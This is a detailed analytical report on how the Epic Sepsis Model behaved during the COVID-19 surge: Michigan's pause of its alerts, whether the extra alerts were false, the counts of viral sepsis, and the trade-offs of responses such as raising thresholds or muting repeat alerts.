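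Some of the remaining decline came from the definition of sepsis. The definition depends partly on when staff take samples for culture, and over the years they took fewer in the first hours of a stay. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from nine to twelve hours after admission to intensive care. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's mergers and partnerships, which had changed its mix of patients, might explain the change in sampling.

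COVID-19 changed vital signs across whole wards within weeks, while the codes for diabetes and heart failure meant the same thing as they had in February. A model that used only vital signs and age would give most COVID-19 patients a high score, with no other data to lower it. A model that also used blood counts could offset some of the increase when a patient's white cell count was normal. Relying on vital signs alone works better when the changes are in paperwork and routine, because those changes don't alter what a pulse of 110 means.

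This reversal is plausible, but the replication can't test it. A broader model would also have used antibiotic orders and breathing tubes as inputs, which could have raised its scores further. Yang and colleagues tested replicas rather than Epic's own models. They had to approximate Epic's inputs, could not find some of them in the Boston data, and studied only intensive care. The ESM is a logistic regression, so the slower decline of the logistic replica is more relevant to it than the network's collapse.

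### Other hospital models in the pandemic

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports on another model used at Michigan, a logistic regression that predicted which patients would catch *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. The model ran every day from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so the scores could not influence care. The AUC was 0.767 over 26,864 hospital stays, compared with 0.778 for the previous year.

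That small drop came from the live data feed rather than from the patients. When the researchers took the later year's records from the same research database as the earlier year's, the AUC was 0.783. In a separate month-by-month comparison of 2019 and 2020, the model generally ranked patients better during the pandemic, except in April, when there were very few cases. The researchers suspect that stricter precautions prevented many of the infections that patients catch from others, which are the hardest to predict.

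The predicted probabilities became less accurate, though. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (lower is better), rose from 0.163 to 0.189, and nearly all of the increase came from changes over time. At a fixed threshold, the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. If the model caught the same share of cases in both years, the share of patients it flagged must have risen by roughly half. A model can therefore rank patients about as well as before and still produce many more alerts.

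Ötles and colleagues also found that 116 of the model's 8,070 inputs differed significantly between the two years. Most were medications and hospital locations, and the researchers attribute the location changes to new COVID-19 units and emptier existing ones. Only one of the 17 vital-sign inputs differed. This is weak evidence against the fever explanation, because the earlier year ran to June 2020 and so included the first surge, and averaging over a full year would hide a few weeks of unusual readings.

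The other example is much weaker. Epifano, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, put two neural networks into a phone app in January 2021, and intensive-care doctors typed in 12 values per patient. The networks had an AUC of 0.87 in development, 0.99 in the 2021 group and 0.88 to 0.89 in 2023. Two inputs, lactate and albumin, had clearly shifted in 2021. The researchers attribute the networks' robustness to their training methods.

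The 2021 result is based on 21 patients with known outcomes, about 80% of whom died. Pairing each of the roughly 17 patients who died with each of the four survivors gives 68 pairs, so an AUC of 0.99 means that the networks ranked about one pair in the wrong order. The doctors' own predictions were right for 95% of the same patients, which suggests that these were easy cases. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how models perform in a pandemic.

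The Michigan result for *C. difficile* doesn't transfer well to the ESM. A laboratory test identifies *C. difficile*, and COVID-19 doesn't make that test positive. Sepsis has no such test, and COVID-19 causes many of the same signs, so the pandemic was far more likely to disrupt a sepsis model.

The *C. difficile* study offers a method for separating the effects of different inputs. Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of inputs at a time with values from the research database and recalculated the AUC to find out where the live feed went wrong. A hospital with the ESM's formula and its own records from 2020 could do something similar by giving the surge patients typical pre-pandemic values for one group of inputs, such as vital signs or medication orders, and counting how many alerts disappeared.

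## Whether the additional alerts were false

Whether the additional alerts were false depends on what counts as sepsis. A nurse in April 2020 might have called an alert false because the patient had COVID-19 and no bacterial infection, while a researcher who counts organ damage from the virus as sepsis might have marked the same alert correct. Neither 2021 letter includes outcomes for the patients who triggered the extra alerts, so the evidence has to come from similar patients, other hospitals and other periods.

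### What the two letters claim

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021), Finlayson and colleagues stated as fact that Michigan had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting". In November, Wong and colleagues wrote that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift", and they listed as a limitation that they had not evaluated the model's accuracy. The November letter is not independent support for the July one, because Karandeep Singh signed both and Wong and colleagues cite the July letter as their source on dataset shift.

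The difference comes partly from the groups' aims. Finlayson and colleagues were writing a guide for clinicians and used Michigan as their opening example. Wong and colleagues set out to count alerts and were careful about what they concluded from the counts.

The July letter hints at the basis for the word "spurious". Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for a mismatch between a model's predictions and their own judgment, "as in the sepsis example above", so the evidence was apparently that bedside staff disagreed with the alerts. Their disagreement matters because nurses have information from seeing the patient that the model lacks, but it is weaker evidence than outcome data. Before the pandemic, about one alert in eight at Michigan was correct. If that proportion had stayed the same while the alert rate across the 24 hospitals rose from 9.4% to 20.5%, nurses would have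 gone from about 8 false alerts per 100 patients a day to about 18. They would have noticed many more false alerts even though the model was no less accurate than before.

Both letters also include worse performance in their definitions of dataset shift. Finlayson and colleagues say it occurs when a system "underperforms" because of a mismatch in the data, and Wong and colleagues call it a phenomenon in which "model performance deteriorates". Under those definitions, calling the Michigan episode dataset shift implies that accuracy fell. If the term means only that the data changed, the episode clearly qualifies, but whether accuracy fell is still unknown. Singh's later comment to Piatek fits this more cautious definition better. He called COVID-19 a "black swan" that had probably affected many models "in ways we don't yet fully understand".

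Wong and colleagues also briefly note that even if the alerts were accurate, many hospitals' sepsis procedures might not suit COVID-19 because they were built around bacterial sepsis. If so, the model could have correctly identified that a patient was developing sepsis but prompted the wrong response.

### How much of the sepsis was viral

That possibility requires a lot of viral sepsis, and the records of the five Mass General Brigham hospitals allow a good count of it. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,469 cases of sepsis associated with the COVID-19 virus and 2,204 cases of presumed bacterial sepsis among 29,615 hospitalizations between March and May 2020. So 40% of the sepsis was viral. Over the whole study, which ran to November 2022, about one in six cases was.

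The definitions of sepsis matter a good deal. Shappell and colleagues started from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance definition, which requires a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient dies or leaves), and one sign of organ dysfunction, such as a ventilator, drugs to raise blood pressure, high lactate, or a sharp change in kidney, liver or platelet values. For COVID-19 patients, they replaced the culture and antibiotics with a positive test or a COVID-19 flag in the record. They counted any oxygen support beyond a simple nasal tube as organ dysfunction, required that the patient had needed some oxygen, and allowed the dysfunction to appear up to 14 days after the test or admission. They used the same broader oxygen rule for presumed bacterial sepsis, but excluded anyone with COVID-19 from that group.

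This sorting wrongly counts a COVID-19 patient whose organs failed because of a bacterial infection as a viral case. Over the whole study, 3.1% of the viral group had a positive blood culture in the first two days, compared with 15.5% of the presumed bacterial group, which suggests that such cases were uncommon at admission. Early sputum cultures don't separate the groups, since about 6% were positive in both. Over the full hospital stay, 19.3% of the viral group had a positive sputum culture, compared with 13.0% of the bacterial group. Some of those cultures surely reflect infections that patients caught while on a ventilator.

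There are also errors in the opposite direction. "Presumed bacterial" means that doctors took a culture and kept giving antibiotics, and most of those patients never had a positive blood culture. In March 2020, when tests were scarce and slow, a patient with undetected COVID-19 who received antibiotics would have been classified as bacterial.

To check the viral definition, two of the physicians read the charts of 200 randomly chosen COVID-19 hospitalizations. Using the Sepsis-3 criteria, they judged that 64 involved sepsis due wholly or largely to the virus. The automated definition flagged 70 hospitalizations, which included 58 of the 64 and, wrongly, 12 others. If it overcounted by the same proportion in spring 2020, correcting for this would reduce the 1,469 cases to about 1,340 and the viral share only slightly, from 40% to 38%.

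Of the 1,469 patients, 490 (33.4%) died in hospital, compared with 13.9% of the presumed bacterial cases in the same months. These were therefore not mild cases included only because the oxygen criterion was lenient.

### What this implies for the flagged patients

Over the whole study, 28.2% of COVID-19 hospitalizations met the definition of viral sepsis, and the chart review gave 32%. Both figures are much higher than the share of ESM alerts that were correct in ordinary times, and they allow a rough test of whether the additional alerts were "spurious".

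If the model had flagged COVID-19 patients at random, about 28% of those flagged would still have had sepsis at some point in their stay. The equivalent figure at Michigan before the pandemic was 12%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the 12% figure counts an alert as correct only if it came before the sepsis began. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) counted alerts at any time up to discharge in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and reported a positive predictive value of 16%, which is still below 28%.

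If sepsis includes viral sepsis, the extra alerts for COVID-19 patients were probably right more often than the alerts in 2019, although most of them may still have been wrong. If sepsis means only bacterial sepsis, they were probably right less often. Fewer than one in twenty Michigan COVID-19 patients with abnormal vital signs or white cell counts had a confirmed bacterial infection in their first days in hospital, and not all of those would have had organ dysfunction. Finlayson and colleagues wrote specifically about "fevers and bacterial sepsis", so their claim is compatible with the Massachusetts counts.

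The comparison could be misleading for several reasons. The five hospitals are in Massachusetts, and the 28.2% covers 33 months. A Michigan team applying its own criteria, which did not count a face mask as organ dysfunction, would have found fewer cases. Nobody knows what fraction of the extra alerts concerned COVID-19 patients. Still, the gap between 28% and 12 or 16% is large. It also fits the first-wave figures for intensive care and deaths that Wong and colleagues cite from a Michigan test of another Epic model, the Deterioration Index.

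However, *Audit of a computerized version of the Manchester triage system*, which examined a different tool, reported that many COVID-19 patients whom a hospital's emergency triage had marked as possible sepsis turned out to have pneumonia without sepsis. The paper called this analysis preliminary and gave no count. The finding agrees with the Massachusetts figures, in which roughly 70% of COVID-19 hospitalizations did not involve sepsis.

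Whether the additional alerts were false depends on which event the ESM should have been predicting. Epic trained the model years before the pandemic, on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Shappell and colleagues note that many clinicians historically equated sepsis with bacterial infection, and that doctors have used the word inconsistently for severe viral illness. The model therefore learned to recognize billed sepsis, which was mostly bacterial. But its score is built from vital signs and blood tests, so it responds to severe illness whatever the cause. A hospital that adopts the modern definition of sepsis can't call an alert wrong just because a virus caused the organ damage.

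### A correct alert and the wrong response

A sepsis alert usually prompts clinicians to quickly order a blood culture and a lactate test and give broad-spectrum antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Kamran and colleagues point out that a federal quality measure in the United States gives hospitals an incentive to take these steps early. Shappell and colleagues write that treatment protocols often presume a bacterial cause and suggest antibiotics and fluids for every patient with sepsis.

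In a patient with COVID-19 alone, antibiotics could not treat the virus but could cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Large volumes of fluid could collect in the already inflamed lungs and make breathing harder. In the spring of 2020, doctors had no established antiviral treatment, so even an accurate warning of viral sepsis gave them little reason to do more than watch the patient closely and have oxygen or a ventilator ready, which they were already doing.

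No study has counted how many alerts in those weeks led to unnecessary antibiotics or fluids, so the harm from such treatment is unknown. The software did not start treatment itself, and at Saint Louis, for example, clinicians could dismiss the prompt. Antibiotics were also common without an alert, since more than half of the Michigan COVID-19 patients received them within two days of admission. The alerts may therefore have changed little for many patients.

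The sputum cultures suggest that a substantial minority of patients with viral sepsis later developed a bacterial infection. For an alert in the second week on a ventilator, the standard response of taking a culture and starting antibiotics could therefore have been appropriate. The ESM could not distinguish these patients from those whose fever came from the virus.

A correct alert can still come too late to be useful if staff already suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they used all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before staff had ordered a culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluids, the AUC was 0.47, which is no better than guessing, and the PPV was 5%. These figures cover October 2018 to December 2020 and do not separate out the pandemic. They suggest that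 an alert often confirmed what a clinician already suspected. On a COVID-19 ward, where staff already knew why the patients were there, a correct alert may have seemed as pointless as a false one.

### Could more sepsis by itself explain the alerts?

If the additional alerts simply reflected more sepsis, the episode would be a case of label shift, and a larger share of the alerts would have been correct than before. This idea makes a prediction about the alert rate. Write $\pi$ for the share of patients with sepsis:

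$$\text{alert rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

The first term counts flagged patients with sepsis, and the second counts flagged patients without it. With Michigan's pre-pandemic sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83%, this simplifies to $0.17 + 0.16\pi$. Each additional percentage point of sepsis adds only 0.16 points to the alert rate, which is why the doubling of sepsis considered earlier produced so few extra alerts. Even if every patient in the hospital had sepsis, the rate would be 33%, less than double the 18% at the pre-pandemic prevalence. The observed alert rate across the 24 hospitals more than doubled, so on these figures label shift cannot explain the rise.

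The test is weaker than it looks, though, because the sensitivity of 33% counts only alerts that came before the onset of sepsis. The spring 2020 alert count also included later alerts, such as those for patients who had been septic for a week and scored above 6 every day. Kamran and colleagues' results up to discharge are a better match. They give a sensitivity of 79% and a PPV of 16%, with sepsis in 4.9% of hospitalizations. These figures imply that the model flagged about 24% of all hospitalizations and had a specificity of about 79%. The table repeats the test with both sets of figures and includes a prevalence of 12.4%, the combined prevalence of viral and bacterial sepsis that Shappell and colleagues found for March–May 2020.

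| Alerts that count | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate at 7% sepsis | At 12.4% | At 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sepsis onset | 33% | 83% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 19.2% |
| Any time up to discharge | 79% | 79% | 25.1% | 28.2% | 29.1% |

With the more generous figures, doubling the share of patients with sepsis raises the alert rate by about a sixth. For the alert rate to double from 25.1%, about half of all patients would need to have sepsis.

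Another problem is that both rows describe whole hospitalizations, while Wong and colleagues counted patients per day. The choice of unit can greatly change the results. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the successor model, ESMv2, on 31,951 hospitalizations. They got an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 and 4% when they treated every score as a separate prediction.

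Patients with sepsis stay in hospital longer, so their share of the patients there on a given day is larger than their share of admissions. At Michigan the median stay was 268 hours with sepsis and 86 hours without it. If one treats these medians as averages, patients with sepsis would make up about 19% of those in hospital on a given day if they accounted for 7% of hospitalizations, and about 34% if they accounted for 14%.

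Daily sensitivity and specificity for the ESM have not been published, but whatever they are, label shift can raise the alert rate only so far. As long as the model flags septic patients at least as often as others, the alert rate can't grow by a larger factor than the share of patients with sepsis. The two can grow by the same factor only if the model never flags anyone without sepsis, because false alarms come from a group that shrinks as sepsis spreads. An increase in sepsis from 19% to 34% of the census is a factor of about 1.8, so label shift could have raised the alert rate from 9.4% to at most about 17%. The hospitals reached 20.5% on day 21 and 23.0% on day 35. For label shift alone to produce even the day-21 rate, at least 42% of inpatients would have had to be septic on an average day, and more given the model's many false alarms.

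That seems too high for 24 hospitals on average, though perhaps not for a New York hospital in the first week of April. The 19% estimate is also crude, and the Massachusetts counts are averaged over three months that included quieter weeks. More sepsis seems to account for some of the rise in alerts, but very probably not all of it.

Ruling out pure label shift shows only that the distribution of the model's inputs had changed among patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both. That change could have made the alerts more or less accurate, so it does not show that the additional alerts were false.

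### Studies that measured accuracy during the pandemic

The largest study of the ESM in these years, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, again including Singh, 2023), covers more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's group for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The table orders the hospitals by how common sepsis was.

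| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick people. If so, a surge that replaced surgical patients with gravely ill ones might have made an ordinary hospital somewhat more like hospitals A and B, where the model was little better than chance.

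This comparison between hospitals is suggestive, but it doesn't show that accuracy changed within any of them. Sepsis rates alone also explain less than they seem to, because the pattern in the table depends largely on two hospitals. Among the other seven, the AUC was 0.69 or 0.70 at the three with the most sepsis and 0.60 at one in the middle. The study began only about two months before the surge, and its published figures treat all thirty months as one period, so they can't show whether accuracy fell during the surge.

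Kamran and colleagues' data are more relevant, since they come from Michigan itself and span the last 17 months before the pandemic and the first ten months of it. Their AUC of 0.62 before sepsis onset is almost the same as the 0.63 from 2018–2019, but the model could still have failed completely in April 2020. If the surge weeks made up 5% of the hospitalizations and the model performed no better than chance throughout them, the overall AUC would fall by less than 0.01.

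Kamran and colleagues write more directly in the same paper that earlier work found the model's discrimination to be similar for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. They cite another study and report no numbers of their own, so the claim deserves only modest weight. If it is correct, the model ranked COVID-19 patients by sepsis risk about as well (or as poorly) as it ranked other patients, but gave those with COVID-19 generally higher scores, much as the *C. difficile* model at Michigan kept its AUC while flagging more patients. The share of correct alerts among COVID-19 patients would then have depended mainly on how many of them had sepsis.

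*Pediatric Emergency Department Sepsis Screening Tool Accuracy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) compares the performance of a simpler automated alert, based on the SIRS criteria, in a children's emergency department over 59,335 visits before the pandemic and 51,990 during it. The share of visits with an alert fell from 7.0% to 6.1%. Sensitivity for septic shock with low blood pressure went from 74.1% to 72.5%, specificity went from 93.2% to 94.0%, and the PPV was 4.1% in both periods.

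During the pandemic, however, the alert worked less well for children who tested positive for COVID-19. Specificity was 87.3%, compared with 94.2% for those who tested negative, so false alarms were more than twice as common among infected children without shock. Sensitivity was also lower, at 60% against 73.3%, though the 60% probably comes from very few cases. The overall figures held up because infected children cannot have made up a large share of visits. An adult hospital in April 2020 had a very different mix of patients. If half of the children had been infected, and specificity in each group had stayed the same, the alert would have gone off for about 9% of children without shock instead of 6%.

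This is the best evidence that COVID-19 made a sepsis alert less accurate for the patients who had it. It applies only partly to the ESM, because children rarely became as ill with COVID-19 as adults did, the SIRS alert has no inputs for antibiotics or breathing tubes, and the outcome was septic shock, which is rarer and more severe than sepsis.

A large study tested simple scores in adults, though it too lacks the comparison one would want. ACP Hospitalist's *Sepsis scores perform poorly in COVID-19 patients, study finds* summarizes records from 90,376 COVID-19 patients, 17.2% of whom died, at 156 American emergency departments between March 2020 and February 2021. Researchers calculated four scores from measurements at arrival. The best was NEWS2, a British early-warning score based on vital signs, but its AUCs were still poor, at 0.59 for death in hospital, 0.60 for intensive care and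 0.61 for a ventilator.

The four scores also flagged different numbers of patients. On NEWS2, 49.8% of patients scored 5 or more, while only 3.8% scored 2 or more on qSOFA, a quick check of breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The patients were the same, so most of the gap comes from how each score weighs fast breathing and low oxygen, which COVID-19 patients often had, against low blood pressure and confusion, which were less common. The number of alerts during the surge therefore depended heavily on which tool a hospital had installed.

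The study can't show whether prediction got worse during the pandemic, because every patient had COVID-19 and there was no comparison group from 2019. It also tested predictions of death and intensive care rather than sepsis, and it used one set of measurements per patient, whereas the ESM calculated new scores throughout the stay. The study does show that vital signs at arrival were a weak guide to which COVID-19 patients would get worse. The ESM also relied on vital signs, so it seems unlikely that it was much better at identifying on arrival the patients who would develop sepsis.

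### From a count of alerts to a loss of accuracy

Later writers have often treated the question as settled. Parmigiani (2023) uses the episode as an opening example in *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules*, a theoretical paper about whether prediction models give consistent results across studies. He writes that Wong and colleagues "quantified the performance" of sepsis models in 24 hospitals, and that COVID-19 worsened their performance, "as captured for example by an increase in the frequency of alerts".

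The 24-hospital analysis counted alerts, and a rise in alerts shows that the model got worse only if the extra alerts were false. In the invented example earlier, alerts rose fivefold while the model stayed just as accurate for any given patient. Parmigiani defines a study as a collection of cases, each with the measurements used for a prediction and the outcome being predicted. The 24-hospital data have no outcomes, so by his definition they are not a study of the model's predictions. His slip doesn't affect his theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on the example, but a reader who knows the episode only from his paper would think that someone had measured a decline in the model's performance.

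Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* goes further and merges separate pieces of work. The article begins with the Michigan validation study of nearly 30,000 patients in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It then credits the same researchers with the explanation about fevers and bacterial sepsis, which comes from Finlayson and colleagues' letter. It says that "as a result" the hospital deactivated the model by April 2020 because of false alerts.

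The validation study could not have prompted the hospital to pause the alerts, because it was published in June 2021, more than a year after the pause. Its data ended in October 2019, before the first COVID-19 patient reached Michigan, so the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis patients before the pandemic.

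## The pause at Michigan and the other ways to respond

### From the first patient to the pause

After Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the hospital's clinical AI committee stopped the alerts three to four weeks after that admission. Neither 2021 letter gives exact dates, but the 24-hospital data imply first cases no later than the week of 15 March, so the pause probably fell between 1 and 18 April.

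The complaints Singh described to Piatek came before anyone had counted the alerts, and Wong and colleagues checked them against alert numbers only later. If Michigan resembled the pooled hospitals, the nurses and the committee reacted quickly. Total alerts jumped by 31% in the week that began 21 days after the first case. A week earlier, the total was only 9% above its old level, although the alert rate had already risen from 9.4% to 15.2%.

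Kamran and colleagues report that the hospital's operations committee chose the alert threshold of 6, while the Clinical Intelligence Committee, which Singh headed, ended the alerts. That committee's deliberations aren't public, so it isn't known whether its members considered a higher threshold.

The published reasons for the decision point to different remedies. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the pause to a change in what fever indicated. Singh told Piatek that nurses' reports of a large rise in alerts led to the pause. A higher threshold can reduce the number of alerts, but it can't fix alerts that have lost their meaning. Both accounts come from Singh or papers he co-wrote, and there is no outside account of the decision to check them against.

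### Paused or decommissioned

Wong and colleagues write that Michigan "paused" the alerts. Finlayson, Singh and their co-authors write that the hospital "deactivated" the model and that the committee decided to "decommission its use", which sounds permanent. The evidence favours "paused", because Michigan stopped only the alerts and kept calculating scores. Kamran and colleagues had those scores for adult hospitalizations up to December 2020.

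Michigan later resumed the alerts, probably by November 2021 and in any case before 11 November 2024. In November 2021 Singh described the threshold of 6 to Piatek in the present tense, and Kamran and colleagues also used the present tense for it in 2024. Wong and colleagues (2026) state that all four of their health systems, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they moved to ESMv2, and their Michigan data start on 11 November 2024. Michigan has not published the date it resumed the alerts or its reasons.

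*Dataset Shift in Clinical AI*, from the newsletter AI in Medicine, fills this gap by reporting that the committee retrained the model on new data and safely redeployed it. However, the letter it cites, by Finlayson and colleagues, does not include this account. Retraining is also unlikely because hospitals could not refit the model before ESMv2. The threshold was 6 before and after the pause, so Michigan most likely switched the same model back on.

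Michigan still used some sepsis notifications. Epic's *Diagnosing Pediatric Sepsis Within Two Minutes*, published in August 2020, praises the hospital for sending early sepsis warnings about children to nurses' phones. The post does not mention the adult model, so it is not evidence that the adult alerts had returned by then.

### Other hospitals, and Epic

The two 2021 letters and the press coverage of them document only one pause, at Michigan. Singh told Piatek that rising sepsis scores were common at hospitals around the country, but he named no other hospital that paused its alerts, changed its threshold or sent the alerts elsewhere. Researchers from the other three health systems co-wrote the 24-hospital letter and would probably have known about a pause at their own hospitals, so the lack of any mention in the letter is weak evidence that those systems left their alerts on. Hospitals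 have little reason to publish a change to an alert setting, so pauses at other systems may well have gone unrecorded.

Epic's public statements that spring were about a different model, the Deterioration Index, which predicts which patients are getting worse. *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (Epic, 2020), dated 22 April, promotes the tool. In May, Epic (2020) identified it by name and announced an update that helped hospitals measure its performance in COVID-19 patients. By then, 21 organizations were using it for more than 16,000 such patients. Neither post mentions sepsis alerts, though Epic's white paper on managing COVID-19 with its software may have covered them.

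The Deterioration Index suited a COVID-19 ward better in one respect, because it predicts whether a patient will get worse, regardless of whether the cause is a bacterium or a virus. Still, a similar update to the sepsis model would have let Michigan check the model's alerts against outcomes.

### Switching the alerts off

A hospital in Michigan's position had at least six options. The table applies each to the 24 hospitals in the week starting on day 21, when 1,363 patients a day set off an alert. The row on COVID-19 patients uses the earlier illustration in which 2,000 of the 6,634 patients had the virus.

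| Response | Patients flagged per day | What a hospital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the alerts off | 0 | A decision |
| Raise the threshold to restore the old total | 953 | Its own recent scores |
| Leave out COVID-19 patients | 435 to 953 | Prompt test results |
| Mute repeat alerts for eight hours | 1,363 | A software rule |
| Send alerts to a central team | 1,363 | Spare staff |
| Retrain the model | Unknown | Outcomes, and access to the weights |

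A hospital that switches the model off will miss the patients whom only the model would have caught. Michigan's pre-pandemic figures allow a rough estimate of how many. Over about 45 weeks the model flagged some 6,900 hospitalizations, or about 150 a week. These included the 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, or about four a week, so staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find each one. At those rates, the hospital would miss about 17 such patients in a month without alerts, or fewer if only some wards had been using them, as in 2019. The surge would have changed these numbers, and nobody has published them for April 2020.

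Detecting sepsis in a patient also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Jercich mentions a study in which the early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another in which the time to antibiotics in an emergency department did not improve. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems in general had not been shown to reliably improve outcomes.

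Later data on the original model suggest that many hospitals would have lost little by pausing it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and uses an alert threshold of 6. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no advance warning. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure is second-hand, but where it holds, pausing the model mostly removes alerts that staff were not acknowledging.

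Unlike the other responses, a pause lets a hospital run the scores silently and later compare them with outcomes, without alerts having changed how staff treated patients. Michigan had such data from April 2020 onwards.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring alerts. The 24 hospitals would have had to drop the lowest-scoring 30% to get from 1,363 alerts a day back to 953. Because they also had fewer patients, they would have had to drop more than half to return to the old number of alerts per patient.

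| Days after first case | Alerts per day | Share to drop for the old total | Share to drop for the old alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,042 | 9% | 38% |
| 21 | 1,363 | 30% | 54% |
| 28 | 1,478 | 36% | 59% |
| 35 | 1,504 | 37% | 59% |

A hospital can easily find the new threshold by sorting its own recent scores. According to Kamran and colleagues, Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, so Michigan could have raised its threshold by two points to 8 and stayed within the vendor's advice. Whether 8 would have been enough is unknown, because nobody has published the distribution of scores during the surge.

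The harm is much harder to work out, since it depends on how many of the 410 dropped alerts were correct. If 12% were, as at Michigan before the pandemic, the hospitals would have lost about 49 correct alerts a day. Alerts at low scores should be correct less often than those at high scores, and at half that accuracy the loss would be about 25. If viral sepsis counts and 28% were correct, the loss would be about 115. The range is one to five correct alerts per hospital per day. Before the pandemic, only about one in five correct alerts at Michigan was for a patient clinicians had missed, so even fewer patients would have gone unnoticed. A hospital could not have known in real time where in this range it was, because it learns which patients had sepsis only afterwards.

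Raising the threshold for all patients could also remove the wrong alerts. Suppose that half of the 1,363 alerts were for COVID-19 patients, and that these patients tended to score higher because of their fevers, fast breathing and ventilators. A threshold that removed 20% of their alerts might remove 40% of everyone else's. Two thirds of the roughly 410 alerts removed would then be for patients without the virus, for whom the score still meant roughly what it had in 2019. The system would no longer flag a patient with an infected surgical wound and a score of 6, but it would still flag COVID-19 patients whom staff were already watching.

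Someone must also remember to lower the threshold when the surge ends, or the model will keep missing patients it used to flag. ESMv2 thresholds transferred poorly between hospitals even outside a surge. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

### Leaving out COVID-19 patients

If the extra alerts came mainly from COVID-19 patients, a hospital could stop alerts for anyone with a positive test. It would still receive alerts for other patients, such as the surgical patient with the infected wound. In the illustration with 2,000 COVID-19 patients, this would remove between 410 and 928 of the 1,363 alerts, depending on how many came from other patients.

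Slow testing was the practical obstacle in March 2020, because many patients would have kept setting off alerts while they waited for a result. A hospital could have avoided this by switching off alerts on its COVID-19 wards, but that would also have switched them off for patients there who were waiting for a result and turned out not to have the virus.

The rule is also based on the assumption that sepsis alerts are useless for people with COVID-19, which is doubtful because many of them had viral sepsis or later caught a bacterial infection. An exclusion that starts with a positive test and never ends would also suppress alerts for those later infections.

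A separate, higher threshold for COVID-19 patients looks better in theory than excluding them. If the model ranked patients with and without the virus about equally well, as the work that Kamran and colleagues cite suggests, a second threshold would stop alerts for the lowest-risk COVID-19 patients first. It would still require a test result, and there is no published example of a hospital trying it.

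### Muting repeat alerts

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold could in principle set off 96 alerts a day. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one cuts the maximum to three. That is a large relief for a nurse who keeps getting alerts about the same patient. It does nothing about the increase that Wong and colleagues measured in 2021, because their count of 1,363 flagged patients already left out repeat alerts.

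Muting may also hide important alerts. In a June 2026 preprint, Tuttle and colleagues tested this on ESMv2 at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, with data from August to October 2024. The software was running silently, so they simulated the muting. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUC was 0.62. When they muted each patient for eight hours after a score of 25 or more, it fell to 0.53, which is close to chance.

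Patients who go on to develop sepsis may often set off an early alert that counts as false because the sepsis is still more than eight hours away, and that alert then silences the ones closer to onset. Early alerts were common. In the first two hours after admission, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with about 2 to 3% after that.

The drop in AUC probably overstates the harm to patients, because staff have already had one alert about any patient whose later alerts are muted. If a nurse kept watching the patient after the first alert, a second adds little. Muting does harm when staff examine the patient, find nothing and move on, then get no further alert as the patient gets worse. The AUC cannot distinguish these cases, since it measures the alerts and not what staff did about them. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing strategies to reduce the alert burden. Both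 positions can be reasonable, because one is about workload and the other about prediction. A mute that ended early if the score rose sharply might help with both, though neither study reports a test of one.

### Sending alerts to a central team

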